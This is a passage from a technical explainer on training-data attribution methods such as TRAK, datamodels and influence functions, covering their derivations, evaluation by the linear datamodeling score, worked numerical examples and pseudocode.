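# TRAK and other random-projection kernel methods for training-data attribution

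## What projected-gradient attribution estimates

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by its effect on one chosen output of the trained model. Someone might use it to find the photographs that led an image classifier to label a dog as a cat, or the documents behind a language model's false date. Projected-gradient methods compute these scores from a handful of trained models. They take each training example's gradient with respect to the model's parameters, compress the gradients with a random projection, and use the result to solve a small regression problem. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method on which most of the others build, Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel.

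### The counterfactual question

"Effect" here is causal and means how the output would change if the model had been trained on a different subset of the data. A training photograph may closely resemble the query (the example whose output needs explaining) without affecting that output, or may affect it considerably despite looking unrelated. We can measure the true effect of a set of examples by deleting them, retraining from scratch and comparing the outputs. Doing this for every subset is impractical because n training examples have 2ⁿ subsets, and each requires at least one training run.

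A neural network computes its outputs from its parameters, a list θ of D numbers that training adjusts, where D can be in the billions. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The gradient of a quantity is a list of D slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the quantity changes as that parameter changes. The Hessian is the D × D table of the loss's second derivatives, the slopes of its slopes, and it describes how the loss curves. Where the curvature is strong, a small step away from the trained parameters raises the loss a lot. The inner product of two lists multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) give 2 + 2 = 4, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) give 2 − 2 = 0.

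Attribution also needs a model output function f(z; θ), which takes a query z and the parameters θ and returns the single number to attribute. This number could be the loss on z or a logit (the network's raw score for an answer before it becomes a probability). For each query, an attribution method returns n scores, one per training example.

Two training runs on identical data can yield different models because the data order and starting parameters are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional attribution methods mostly ignored this. The output after training on a given subset is therefore a random quantity, and the usual target is its average over runs. Predicting what one specific model would have output, with its random seed held fixed, is harder. *MAGIC* (2025) explains that averaging perfect predictions for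 many specific models gives a perfect prediction of the average, but the individual predictions can't be recovered from that average.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the question as ordinary supervised learning. Draw a random half of the training set, train a network on it, and record its output on the query. Repeat many times. Every run yields a pair: a list of n ones and zeros marking which examples were present, and the output that followed. A datamodel is a predictor fitted to those pairs, and the linear version has the form

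output after training on S′ ≈ β₀ + (sum of βᵢ over the examples i in S′).

The weight βᵢ is the attribution score of example i. The fit includes a penalty on the size of the weights that drives most of them to zero, which assumes that any one prediction depends on few training examples. The only information the fit uses about each example is whether it was in the training set, not what it contains.

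The linear predictions are surprisingly accurate, given that hundreds of steps of non-convex optimization lie between the subset and the output. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they correlated above 0.99 with the outputs of networks trained on fresh subsets, once Ilyas and colleagues had averaged 100 networks per subset to remove the noise. That figure pools many test images, so part of it must come from some images being easier than others. A test with non-random removals is more persuasive. Ilyas and colleagues deleted between 10 and 1,280 chosen images, retrained, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual changes. For about half of the 300 test images they examined, they used the weights to identify 250 or fewer training images whose removal should flip the network's prediction.

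One pool of networks serves every query, but the pool has to be enormous. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on half-size subsets of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and a machine with eight A100s trained 40,000 a day, so the whole pool took about a week of that machine's time. Park and colleagues also fitted datamodels on up to 300,000 models for CIFAR-10 when they used them as a baseline. These networks were very small, and larger ones take longer to train. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Park and colleagues put the computing time for a pool of only 30,000 networks at 525,000 minutes on a single A100, which is about a year. They describe datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts, accurate but usually too computationally demanding to use. The approach is infeasible for a large language model.

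### The linear datamodeling score

Datamodels suggest a way to test any attribution method. Most methods treat the importance of a group of examples as the sum of its members' scores, so the scores imply a prediction for every subset. Park and colleagues defined the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as the rank correlation between the summed scores for random subsets and the outputs of networks retrained on those subsets.

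Take a training set of four examples, and suppose a method gives them the scores 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 for some query. Draw four subsets of two examples each, add up the scores in each subset, then train a network on each and record its output:

| Examples in the subset | Summed score | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
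| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.1 | 4 | 0.7 | 4 |

The method ranks the middle two subsets in the wrong order. Spearman's formula for m untied items is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here that gives 1 − 6(0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Only the order matters, so the scores need not be in the same units as the output. A real evaluation computes this correlation for each query and averages the results, so predicting which queries are easy does not raise a method's score.

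To grade a method, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random half-size subsets, or 500 networks in all, and used 2,000 queries. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) note in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that the LDS has since become the standard measure in the field, but that the computation it requires limits its use to small models. They also show that a raw LDS understates a method's quality, because averaging five networks leaves some seed noise in the "true" outputs and no attribution method can predict that noise. For a typical CIFAR-10 query, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. By their formula, the noise divides an ordinary correlation by √(1 + 3.43/5), or about 1.3, so even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.77.

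The LDS inherits the assumption that the effect of removing a set of training examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, states this assumption explicitly. It can fail for near-duplicates. If two almost identical photographs both support a prediction, removing either one changes little because the other remains, but removing both may change the prediction far more than the sum of the two individual effects. Datamodel weights reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. They are estimated from random half-size subsets in which the near-duplicate is often missing, so they measure something closer to an average effect than to the effect of one deletion from the full set. More generally, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different functions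 of the training subset can share the same list of individual scores. Summing the scores then discards the joint effects that distinguish those functions.

### Influence functions, the cheap alternative

Statisticians had a way to avoid retraining long before deep learning, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. Instead of deleting training example zᵢ, increase its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount and ask how fast the query's output changes. With θ* for the trained parameters, L for the loss, H for the Hessian of the average training loss and ∇ for a gradient, the answer is

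influence of zᵢ on z = −∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; θ*).

Deleting the example changes its weight by −1/n, so multiplying the influence by −1/n gives the predicted change. In the formula, read from right to left, the training example's gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian rescales that push according to what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points, so the parameters move further in directions where the loss on those points changes little. The inner product with the query's gradient then converts this movement into a change in output. Both gradients and the Hessian are computed from one trained network.

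The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a single bowl) and that training reached its minimum. Koh and Liang found that predictions closely matched actual retraining for logistic regression, a linear classifier that meets both conditions. Deep networks meet neither condition. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Since the Hessian was exact, approximate inversion cannot explain these failures, although it adds further errors in larger networks.

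Judging by later work, the weak point of influence functions seems to be the shortcut through a Hessian at the final parameters, more than the plan of predicting retraining from a derivative. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that the estimates match retraining poorly in neural networks but match a different quantity well, roughly the effect of a change that keeps the network close to its present parameters and predictions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues have since derived influence functions without assuming convexity. But the Hessian of a real network often has flat or downward-curving directions, and *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the standard fixes shift the target away from the effect of leaving an example out. The exact derivative predicts retraining almost perfectly, and the MAGIC method computes it by differentiating backward through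 the entire training run. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every query, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of queries.

### Kernels and random projections

A kernel is a function that takes two examples and returns a measure of their similarity. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) describes the relevant kind, in which two inputs are similar if the parameter change that moves the network's output on one also moves its output on the other. Suppose a network has two parameters and its output has gradient (1, 2) on example a, (2, 1) on example b and (2, −1) on example c. The smallest parameter step that raises the output on a by 0.1 is (0.02, 0.04). To first order, that step raises the output on b by 0.02 × 2 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.08 and leaves the output on c unchanged. For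 this network, a is similar to b and unrelated to c, regardless of how alike the examples look. The inner products of a's gradient with those of b and c are 4 and 0, which are proportional to these output changes.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this kernel governs how a network's outputs evolve under gradient descent, and that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In a network of finite width, the kernel changes during training, so it depends on when it is measured. *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) studies the after-kernel, which uses the gradients at the end of training. Treating those gradients as fixed turns the network into a linear model whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels or words, and linear models have good formulas for the effect of deleting an example. How closely a real network follows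 this linear model has to be tested empirically.

Such a linear model has as many inputs as the network has parameters, D, which is far too many. Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a D × k matrix of random numbers, with k much smaller than D. Each of the k new coordinates is a random mixture of all the old ones. The product of matching coordinates from two shortened gradients, suitably scaled, is a noisy estimate of the original inner product that is right on average, and averaging k of these products makes the noise small. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) bounds how much projection is likely to distort the distances between gradients. When Park and colleagues attributed the outputs of a language model with 300 million parameters, they kept 4,000 numbers per gradient, a 75,000-fold reduction. However, attribution formulas also invert a matrix built from the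 gradients, and *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) observes that preserving distances does not determine how projection affects an inverse.

### What TRAK joined together

Most of TRAK's components predate its publication in 2023. The formula for deleting an example from a logistic regression dates to Daryl Pregibon's work in 1981. Wojnowicz and colleagues used random projections to speed up influence estimates for linear models in 2016, and Achille and colleagues computed influence through a linearized network in 2021, though they altered the network's activations and loss. For TRAK, Park and colleagues linearized an ordinary trained classifier at its final parameters, projected the gradients, applied Pregibon's formula with some terms dropped, and averaged over several networks trained on random subsets. An optional last step sets small scores to zero.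 In their tests, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels did, using roughly a hundredth of the computation.

TRAK scores agree only loosely with datamodel weights on individual examples. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two was 0.26 with 100 networks, measured over training examples with a nonzero datamodel weight. For influence functions, it was 0.03. A list of scores can evidently rank whole subsets usefully despite such loose agreement, but the disagreement matters to anyone using the list to pick out the top ten examples.

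In practice a user carries out these steps:

1. Choose the queries and the model output function.
2. Train several networks on random subsets of the data, or collect saved checkpoints from existing runs.
3. For each network, compute the gradient of the output function on every training example and every query.
4. Multiply each gradient by the random matrix and store the short result, the projected gradient φ(z).
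5. Combine the projected gradients into scores with the regression formula, averaging over the networks.
6. Sort the training examples by score. Those at the top, the proponents, are the ones whose presence should most raise the output.

Park and colleagues released a software library that computes the gradients, projections and scores. The user mostly has to supply the trained networks and choose how many to use and how many coordinates to keep.

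## Computing TRAK scores from one trained model

TRAK replaces a neural network with a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, then applies Pregibon's leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. One trained network is enough to score every training example, although scores from a single network are noisy.

### Leaving one example out of a logistic regression

Logistic regression computes its logit as a weighted sum of the inputs, f = θᵀx. If we flip the signs of the inputs for examples with the negative label, f is always the logit of the correct class. The model then assigns probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) to the correct class of example i, and the loss is −log pᵢ = log(1 + e^(−f)).

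The slope of this loss with respect to f is −(1 − pᵢ), and its second derivative is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). An example that the model already gets right with probability 0.99 therefore pushes its own logit upward with a force of only 0.01, while an example at 0.5 pushes with a force of 0.5. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is −(1 − pᵢ)xᵢ, and the Hessian of the total loss is

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

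where xᵢxᵢᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in xᵢ.

At the trained parameters θ* the gradients of all n examples cancel. Deleting example i breaks the balance: the remaining examples now have a total gradient of (1 − pᵢ)xᵢ, exactly the part that example i used to cancel. An exact refit would follow that gradient through many steps to a new minimum. Newton's method treats the loss as a quadratic bowl and jumps to its bottom, and Pregibon's estimate makes just one such jump:

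θ* − θ₋ᵢ ≈ H₋ᵢ⁻¹ xᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

Here θ₋ᵢ stands for the parameters after the deletion and H₋ᵢ for the Hessian of the remaining examples.

As it stands, the estimate needs a new matrix inverse for each of the n examples. But H₋ᵢ differs from H only by the single term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind. Writing w for pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and x for xᵢ,

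(H − w xxᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + w H⁻¹xxᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − w xᵀH⁻¹x).

Multiply both sides by x and write h for the number w xᵀH⁻¹x. The right-hand side becomes H⁻¹x(1 + h/(1 − h)), which is H⁻¹x/(1 − h). So one inverse, H⁻¹, serves for every deletion. An inner product with the input x of the query z turns the parameter change into a change in the query's logit:

f(z) with all the data − f(z) without example i ≈ xᵀH⁻¹xᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ).

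A positive value means the example raises the query's logit. Statisticians call hᵢ the leverage of example i. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature in the example's own direction comes from the example itself. The leverages sum to the number of parameters, so when examples far outnumber parameters, most leverages are close to zero and dividing by 1 − hᵢ barely changes the result.

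A single step only approximates a full refit. Breheny notes in lecture slides on regression that one-step approximations are usually pretty good but may be far off when a single point has a very large influence. This seems to be the least worrying of TRAK's approximations. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) proved that, under some regularity conditions, the error from this step is negligible relative to the influence itself for models with fewer parameters than training examples.

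### Turning the network into a regression on gradients

A neural network's logit is not a weighted sum of its inputs, but close to the trained parameters it is approximately linear in the parameters. The first-order Taylor expansion around θ* is

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + g(z)ᵀ(θ − θ*), with g(z) = ∇f(z; θ*).

The expansion is a good approximation only if changing the training data moves the parameters a little. For example, if a two-layer network has output θ₁θ₂x and training ended at θ* = (2, 3), then for x = 1 the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). If retraining on slightly different data moved the parameters to (2.1, 3.1), the true output would be 6.51 and the expansion would give 6.5. If it moved them to (3, 4), the true output would be 12 and the expansion would give 11.

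Regrouping the terms gives f(z; θ) ≈ θᵀg(z) + b(z), where the offset b(z) = f(z; θ*) − g(z)ᵀθ* does not depend on θ. This is a logistic regression with the gradient g(z) as the input in place of x, plus a constant offset for each example. The offsets affect derivatives with respect to θ only through the probabilities pᵢ, so the leave-one-out derivation is unchanged. We don't need to compute the offsets, because the expansion is exact at θ* and pᵢ is therefore the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. For a classifier with more than two classes, Park and colleagues take f to be log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the correct class, which keeps the problem a single binary logistic regression.

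Random projection then reduces each gradient gᵢ from D numbers to k, giving the projected gradient φᵢ = Pᵀgᵢ, where P is the D × k random matrix. This is equivalent to letting the parameters move only along the k columns of P. If θ = θ* + Pu for some vector u of k numbers, the linearized output is f(z; θ*) + φ(z)ᵀu, so the linearized model is a logistic regression with k parameters instead of D.

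Stack the projected training gradients as the rows of an n × k matrix Φ, and let R be the diagonal matrix that holds the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The Hessian of the small regression is ΦᵀRΦ. At this point Park and colleagues simplified the formula by dropping the weights R and the division by 1 − hᵢ. The score of training example i for query z is then

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

If a linear model were fitted to the projected gradients by ordinary least squares, φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ would be the amount by which its prediction for z rises when the target value of training example i goes up by one. TRAK multiplies this by 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the network's confidence in the correct answer for example i. A training example therefore gets a high score when increasing its target value would substantially raise the regression's prediction for the query and the network has not fitted the example completely.

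Rescaling the random matrix P doesn't change the score. Doubling every entry, for example, doubles both φ(z) and φᵢ but divides (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ by four, so the factors cancel. Without a ridge term, the number of coordinates k can't exceed n, because ΦᵀΦ would have no inverse.

Park and colleagues point out that the derivation extends beyond classification to any loss that is convex in the model output, with the slope of the loss replacing 1 − pᵢ. For the squared error ½(y − f)², this factor is the residual y − f. Every weight in R is then 1, so dropping R does not change the scores.

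### The same score as an influence function

Koh and Liang's influence function leads to the same formula by a different route. It needs the gradient of the loss on example i, which is −(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ, and the Hessian of the loss. For a nonlinear network, differentiating the loss on example i twice gives

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ − (1 − pᵢ) ∇²f(zᵢ; θ*).

The term with ∇²f comes from the curvature of the network's output. It takes a lot of computation and can give the Hessian negative eigenvalues. The Gauss–Newton approximation drops this term and keeps Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)gᵢgᵢᵀ, which is always positive semidefinite. Because ∇²f is zero for a linear model, the approximation is exact for the linearized network, and both derivations give the same result.

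Putting the Gauss–Newton matrix into the influence formula, and adjusting the sign and the factor of 1/n for a deletion, gives

g(z)ᵀ (Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) gⱼgⱼᵀ)⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

as the predicted drop in the query's logit. Projecting the gradients and setting all the weights pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) to 1 produces the TRAK score. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, accordingly classify single-model TRAK as a Gauss–Newton influence function with no ridge term and equal weights. The leverage never appears on this route, because an influence function describes a tiny change in an example's weight, and such a change leaves the curvature as it was.

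Dropping the weights changes the scale of the score. Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, ΦᵀΦ overstates the curvature at least fourfold, and the score of a training example on itself is at least four times too small. A TRAK score of 0.3 therefore does not mean that deleting the example would lower the logit by 0.3. Only comparisons between scores are meaningful, which is enough for the LDS.

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) describes single-model TRAK differently, as an influence function with the empirical Fisher matrix. That is another common stand-in for the Hessian, and it sums the products of loss gradients, so each gᵢgᵢᵀ gets the weight (1 − pᵢ)². The argument divides every logit by a temperature T and lets T grow without limit, which pushes all the probabilities to one half. In that limit the two matrices are proportional. For the probabilities that a trained network really produces,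 the weights are far apart:

| Probability of the correct answer | Weight in TRAK | Weight in Gauss–Newton | Weight in the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

TRAK's matrix is more accurately described as a Gauss–Newton matrix with equal weights than as an empirical Fisher matrix. The empirical Fisher matrix gives almost no weight to examples that the network has learned well, whereas TRAK gives them the same weight as any other example.

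Both routes assume that training reached a minimum, and real training runs usually stop short of one. Wei and colleagues worked out the influence function without this assumption. Let Δ be the further parameter change that finishing the training on the full dataset would bring about, according to the same quadratic approximation. In their formula the factor 1 − pᵢ becomes

(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢᵀΔ.

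To first order, this is the gap that would remain on example i after training finished. TRAK instead uses the current gap, which amounts to setting Δ to zero. All the existing influence methods that Wei and colleagues compare make this simplification, which avoids the need to compute Δ.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three training examples and projection has reduced each gradient to two numbers. The query's projected gradient is (1, 1). The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

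The columns of Φ are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), so the rows of ΦᵀΦ are (2, 1) and (1, 5). Its determinant is 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 9, and the rows of its inverse are (5, −1)/9 and (−1, 2)/9. Multiplying the inverse by the query gives (4/9, 1/9). The inner product of this vector with each training gradient, multiplied by 1 − pᵢ, is the TRAK score:

| Example | φᵢ | 1 − pᵢ | φ(z)ᵀφᵢ | Score without the inverse | φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ | TRAK score |
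|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 4/9 | 0.044 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 5/9 | 0.278 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2/9 | 0.022 |

Example 2 ranks first with or without the inverse matrix, because its gradient points in the same direction as the query and the model is still unsure about it. The raw inner product scores example 3 twice as high as example 1 because its gradient is twice as long, but the inverse matrix reverses their order. Example 3's gradient lies entirely along the second coordinate, where the squared training gradients add up to 5, compared with 2 for the first. The training data constrain the parameters more in that direction, so a gradient of the same length changes them less. The inverse matrix turns the query (1, 1) into (4/9, 1/9), which gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second. Example 3's gradient is only twice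 as long as example 1's, so example 3 ends up with the lower score.

Restoring the first of the two dropped terms, the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), gives 0.248, 1.553 and 0.124, which are the TRAK scores multiplied by about 5.6, so the order doesn't change. Restoring the division by 1 − hᵢ as well gives 0.40, 6.94 and 0.80, which puts example 3 back above example 1. With three examples and two parameters, the leverages average two thirds, and example 3 has a leverage of 0.84. Most of the resistance along the second coordinate came from example 3 itself, and TRAK's simplified formula doesn't account for the loss of that resistance when the example is deleted.

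The problem disappears in larger datasets. If the training set held a hundred copies of each example and we deleted one copy, all the leverages would be below 0.01. The complete formula would then give 0.0025, 0.0156 and 0.0013, which ranks the examples in the same order as TRAK. So TRAK's shortcut is safe as long as no single example accounts for much of the curvature in its own direction.

### Which terms matter in practice

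Park and colleagues tested the terms by removing or restoring them and measuring the LDS on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. They used a projection size of 2,000 and averaged over several networks.

| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.499 |
| With the division by 1 − hᵢ restored | 0.499 |
| With the division and the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) restored | 0.430 |
| With only the weights restored | 0.403 |
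| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

Nearly all of the accuracy depends on the inverse matrix. Without it, the score is a weighted inner product of gradients, much like TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020), which sums such products over checkpoints saved during training. TracIn also reached 0.056 on CIFAR-2, even with 100 networks. The reversal in the worked example evidently extends to larger problems. Raw gradient similarity gives too much credit to directions that many training examples share, and a real network has thousands of directions where this error can occur.

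Surprisingly, the weights lowered the LDS by about a fifth in this test, even though the derivation calls for them. Park and colleagues say in the main text of the TRAK paper that the weights have little effect on the estimates, and they don't explain the drop. One plausible reason is that a trained network is confident about most of its training set. An example at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, while an example at p = 0.999 has a weight of about 0.001. The few uncertain examples would therefore determine most of a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, making its inverse unstable. Giving every example the same weight uses the whole dataset to estimate the curvature.

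CIFAR-2 has 10,000 training images, so with 2,000 coordinates the average leverage is 0.2, and the leverage correction divides each score by roughly 0.8. Dividing every score by the same number cannot change a ranking, and the differences in leverage between images were apparently too small to matter. With the weights restored, the division raised the LDS slightly, from 0.403 to 0.430.

The smaller differences in the table warrant caution because Park and colleagues used CIFAR-2 as their main test bed while designing TRAK, so their choice of which terms to drop may partly fit that dataset. The collapse without the inverse matrix is far too large for this to explain. The advantage of equal weights might not carry over to a network that predicts its training data with less confidence, such as a language model trained on each document once.

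With only one network, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 was 0.096. Park and colleagues note that this still beats every earlier gradient-based method they evaluated, but it is far below 0.499, and most of the difference comes from averaging over networks.

Wei and colleagues tested single-model TRAK in a different setting, where someone has a finished model but cannot retrain it from scratch. They trained the model further with and without one training example and recorded the difference in loss on a test example. They averaged this difference over 100 random orderings of the data and repeated the procedure for 50 or 100 training examples per dataset, using datasets of tables, photographs and text. TRAK scores from one model did not approximate these differences well. Plain inner products of gradients were at first among the most accurate of the methods tested, but they became less accurate as the further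 training went on. Wei and colleagues attribute TRAK's poor results partly to the lack of an ensemble and partly to the change of target, since the LDS measures the effects of retraining rather than further training. Under either explanation, TRAK's formula is a weak estimator when applied to a single model, though it may still be useful as part of an ensemble.

### Soft-thresholding

TRAK gives practically every training example a nonzero score, whereas most datamodel weights are zero. Soft-thresholding is a standard way to remove noise when the true signal is sparse. It moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount λ and sets a score to zero if it would cross over:

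- a score above λ becomes the score minus λ
- a score below −λ becomes the score plus λ
- any other score becomes 0

With λ = 0.15, the scores 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 become 0.35, 0.15, −0.05 and 0.

Small errors matter because the LDS adds up scores over thousands of examples. If the score of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images had an independent error of about 0.001, the combined errors would shift the sums for random half-size subsets about as much as one true score of 0.22 would, since √50,000 is about 224. Removing the small scores removes most of that noise, but also some small true effects.

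Park and colleagues found that soft-thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on CIFAR-2 or QNLI, which have two classes each. QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may or may not answer them. They suggest this is because with more classes, each output depends on fewer training examples, so the true scores are sparser.

The TRAK paper sets λ separately for each query so that a fixed number of scores remains. For CIFAR-10, that number was chosen by cross-validation on the networks already trained for the ensemble, provided there were at least 20. Each network was trained on a known random subset, so its subset and output can be used to compute an LDS without extra training. For ImageNet, the paper uses 1,000 scores per query because an average class has about 1,300 training images. Someone with a single network cannot cross-validate this way and would have to choose the number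 as was done for ImageNet.

Soft-thresholding subtracts the same amount from every surviving positive score, so the top examples keep their order, and only the order among the examples set to zero is lost. It helps predict the effect of changing the training set but makes no difference to someone who wants to read the ten strongest proponents. In a compatible theoretical result, Tong and colleagues find that a threshold near the size of the scores that unrelated examples receive can separate strong influences from negligible ones more cleanly, but does not preserve exact magnitudes or the full ranking.

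### The procedure in full

For one trained network, the whole computation is short:

```
Input:  trained parameters θ*, training examples z_1 ... z_n,
        queries, projection size k
Output: one score per training example for each query

P ← D × k matrix of independent standard normal numbers

for i = 1 ... n:
    φ_i ← Pᵀ ∇f(z_i; θ*)         # projected gradient
    r_i ← 1 − p(z_i; θ*)         # gap to certainty

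Φ ← n × k matrix with rows φ_1 ... φ_n
A ← ΦᵀΦ                          # k × k
W ← Φ A⁻¹                        # n × k

for each query z:
    φ ← Pᵀ ∇f(z; θ*)             # same P as for the training set
    for i = 1 ... n:
        score_i ← r_i × (row i of W · φ)
    optionally soft-threshold the scores
```

The queries have to be projected with the same random matrix as the training examples. With a different matrix, the coordinates of φ and φᵢ would refer to unrelated directions, so their products would be meaningless.

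The loop over the training set takes the most computation because it needs a separate gradient for each example. It doesn't involve the queries, so a user can run it once and keep W and the gaps rᵢ. Each new query then requires one gradient, one projection and one multiplication by an n × k matrix.

The source code of the released TRAK library follows the same steps. It multiplies the matrix of projected gradients by its transpose, inverts the result in 32-bit precision, and stores the product of the gradients and that inverse until the query gradients are available. According to TRAK's *API reference*, users can add a ridge term before the inversion, but it defaults to zero, as in the formula above.

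## Choosing the model output to attribute

Every TRAK score depends on the model output function f, which determines what the scores explain. *MAGIC* treats the output as a measurement made on the trained model, so one model can be used to study many questions. Suppose a ten-class classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a cat. Scores for the output "cat" identify the training images that contributed to the mistake, while scores for "dog" identify images that support the correct answer. With ten classes, the second ranking need not be the reverse of the first.

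The choice of model output f also limits how accurate the scores can be, because some outputs fit the method's assumptions much better than others. TRAK treats f as linear in the parameters, and summing the scores treats the training examples' effects on f as roughly additive.

### Turning a thousand classes into one logistic regression

A binary classifier has a single logit, which is the natural f. A classifier with c classes has c logits, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Splitting the problem into pairs of classes would give about c² binary problems, or a million for ImageNet. Park and colleagues avoided this by using the label. With p for the probability of the correct class, they set

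f = log(p/(1 − p)).

This is the log-odds of the correct class against all the others together. It follows that exp(−f) = (1 − p)/p, so 1 + exp(−f) = 1/p, and therefore

log(1 + exp(−f)) = −log p.

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss normally used to train classifiers. The left-hand side is the loss of a binary logistic regression with logit f, in which every example has the positive label. The identity is exact for any number of classes, so even a 1,000-class problem becomes a single logistic regression once f is linearized.

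In terms of logits, f is the correct logit minus log Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the incorrect classes. If the correct logit is 2 and the others are 1 and 0, then f = 2 − log(e + 1) ≈ 0.69. Ilyas and colleagues used a slightly different margin for their datamodels, the correct logit minus the largest incorrect one, which is 1 in this example.

### Why log-odds are easier to linearize than the loss

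The two quantities respond very differently as a network becomes confident:

| p | Odds | f | Loss | Change in loss per unit of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.105 | −0.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.010 | −0.01 |

Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9 increases f by 2.20, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases f by 2.40. The loss falls by 0.588 in the first step but by only 0.095 in the second. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, and deleting some training images would bring it back to 0.5. A linear approximation of the loss as a function of f, taken at 0.99, predicts a rise of 0.01 × 4.60 = 0.046. The actual rise is 0.683, about 15 times larger.

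Park and colleagues say f should be chosen to linearize as much of the model as possible without linearizing too much. The parameters determine f, and f determines the loss. TRAK linearizes f in the parameters and keeps the loss as an exact function of f. If nothing is linearized, the single Newton step has to handle all the curvature of both the network and the loss, which is essentially what an influence function with the full Hessian does.

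If f is the loss itself, TRAK's linearization of f makes the loss linear in the parameters. A linear loss has no curvature and no minimum, so there is no regression to solve. TRAK's simplified formula still produces scores because it omits the curvature weights, but ΦᵀΦ becomes the empirical Fisher matrix, to which well-learned examples contribute little.

The choice between loss and log-odds matters less when it applies only to the query. The gradient of the loss on the query is −(1 − p) times the gradient of f, and this factor is the same for every training example. With one network, switching between them therefore reverses the ranking of training examples but doesn't otherwise change it. With an ensemble, the factor differs between networks, so attributing the loss gives the most weight to the networks that assign the lowest probability to the correct answer.

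### The limit on additive predictions

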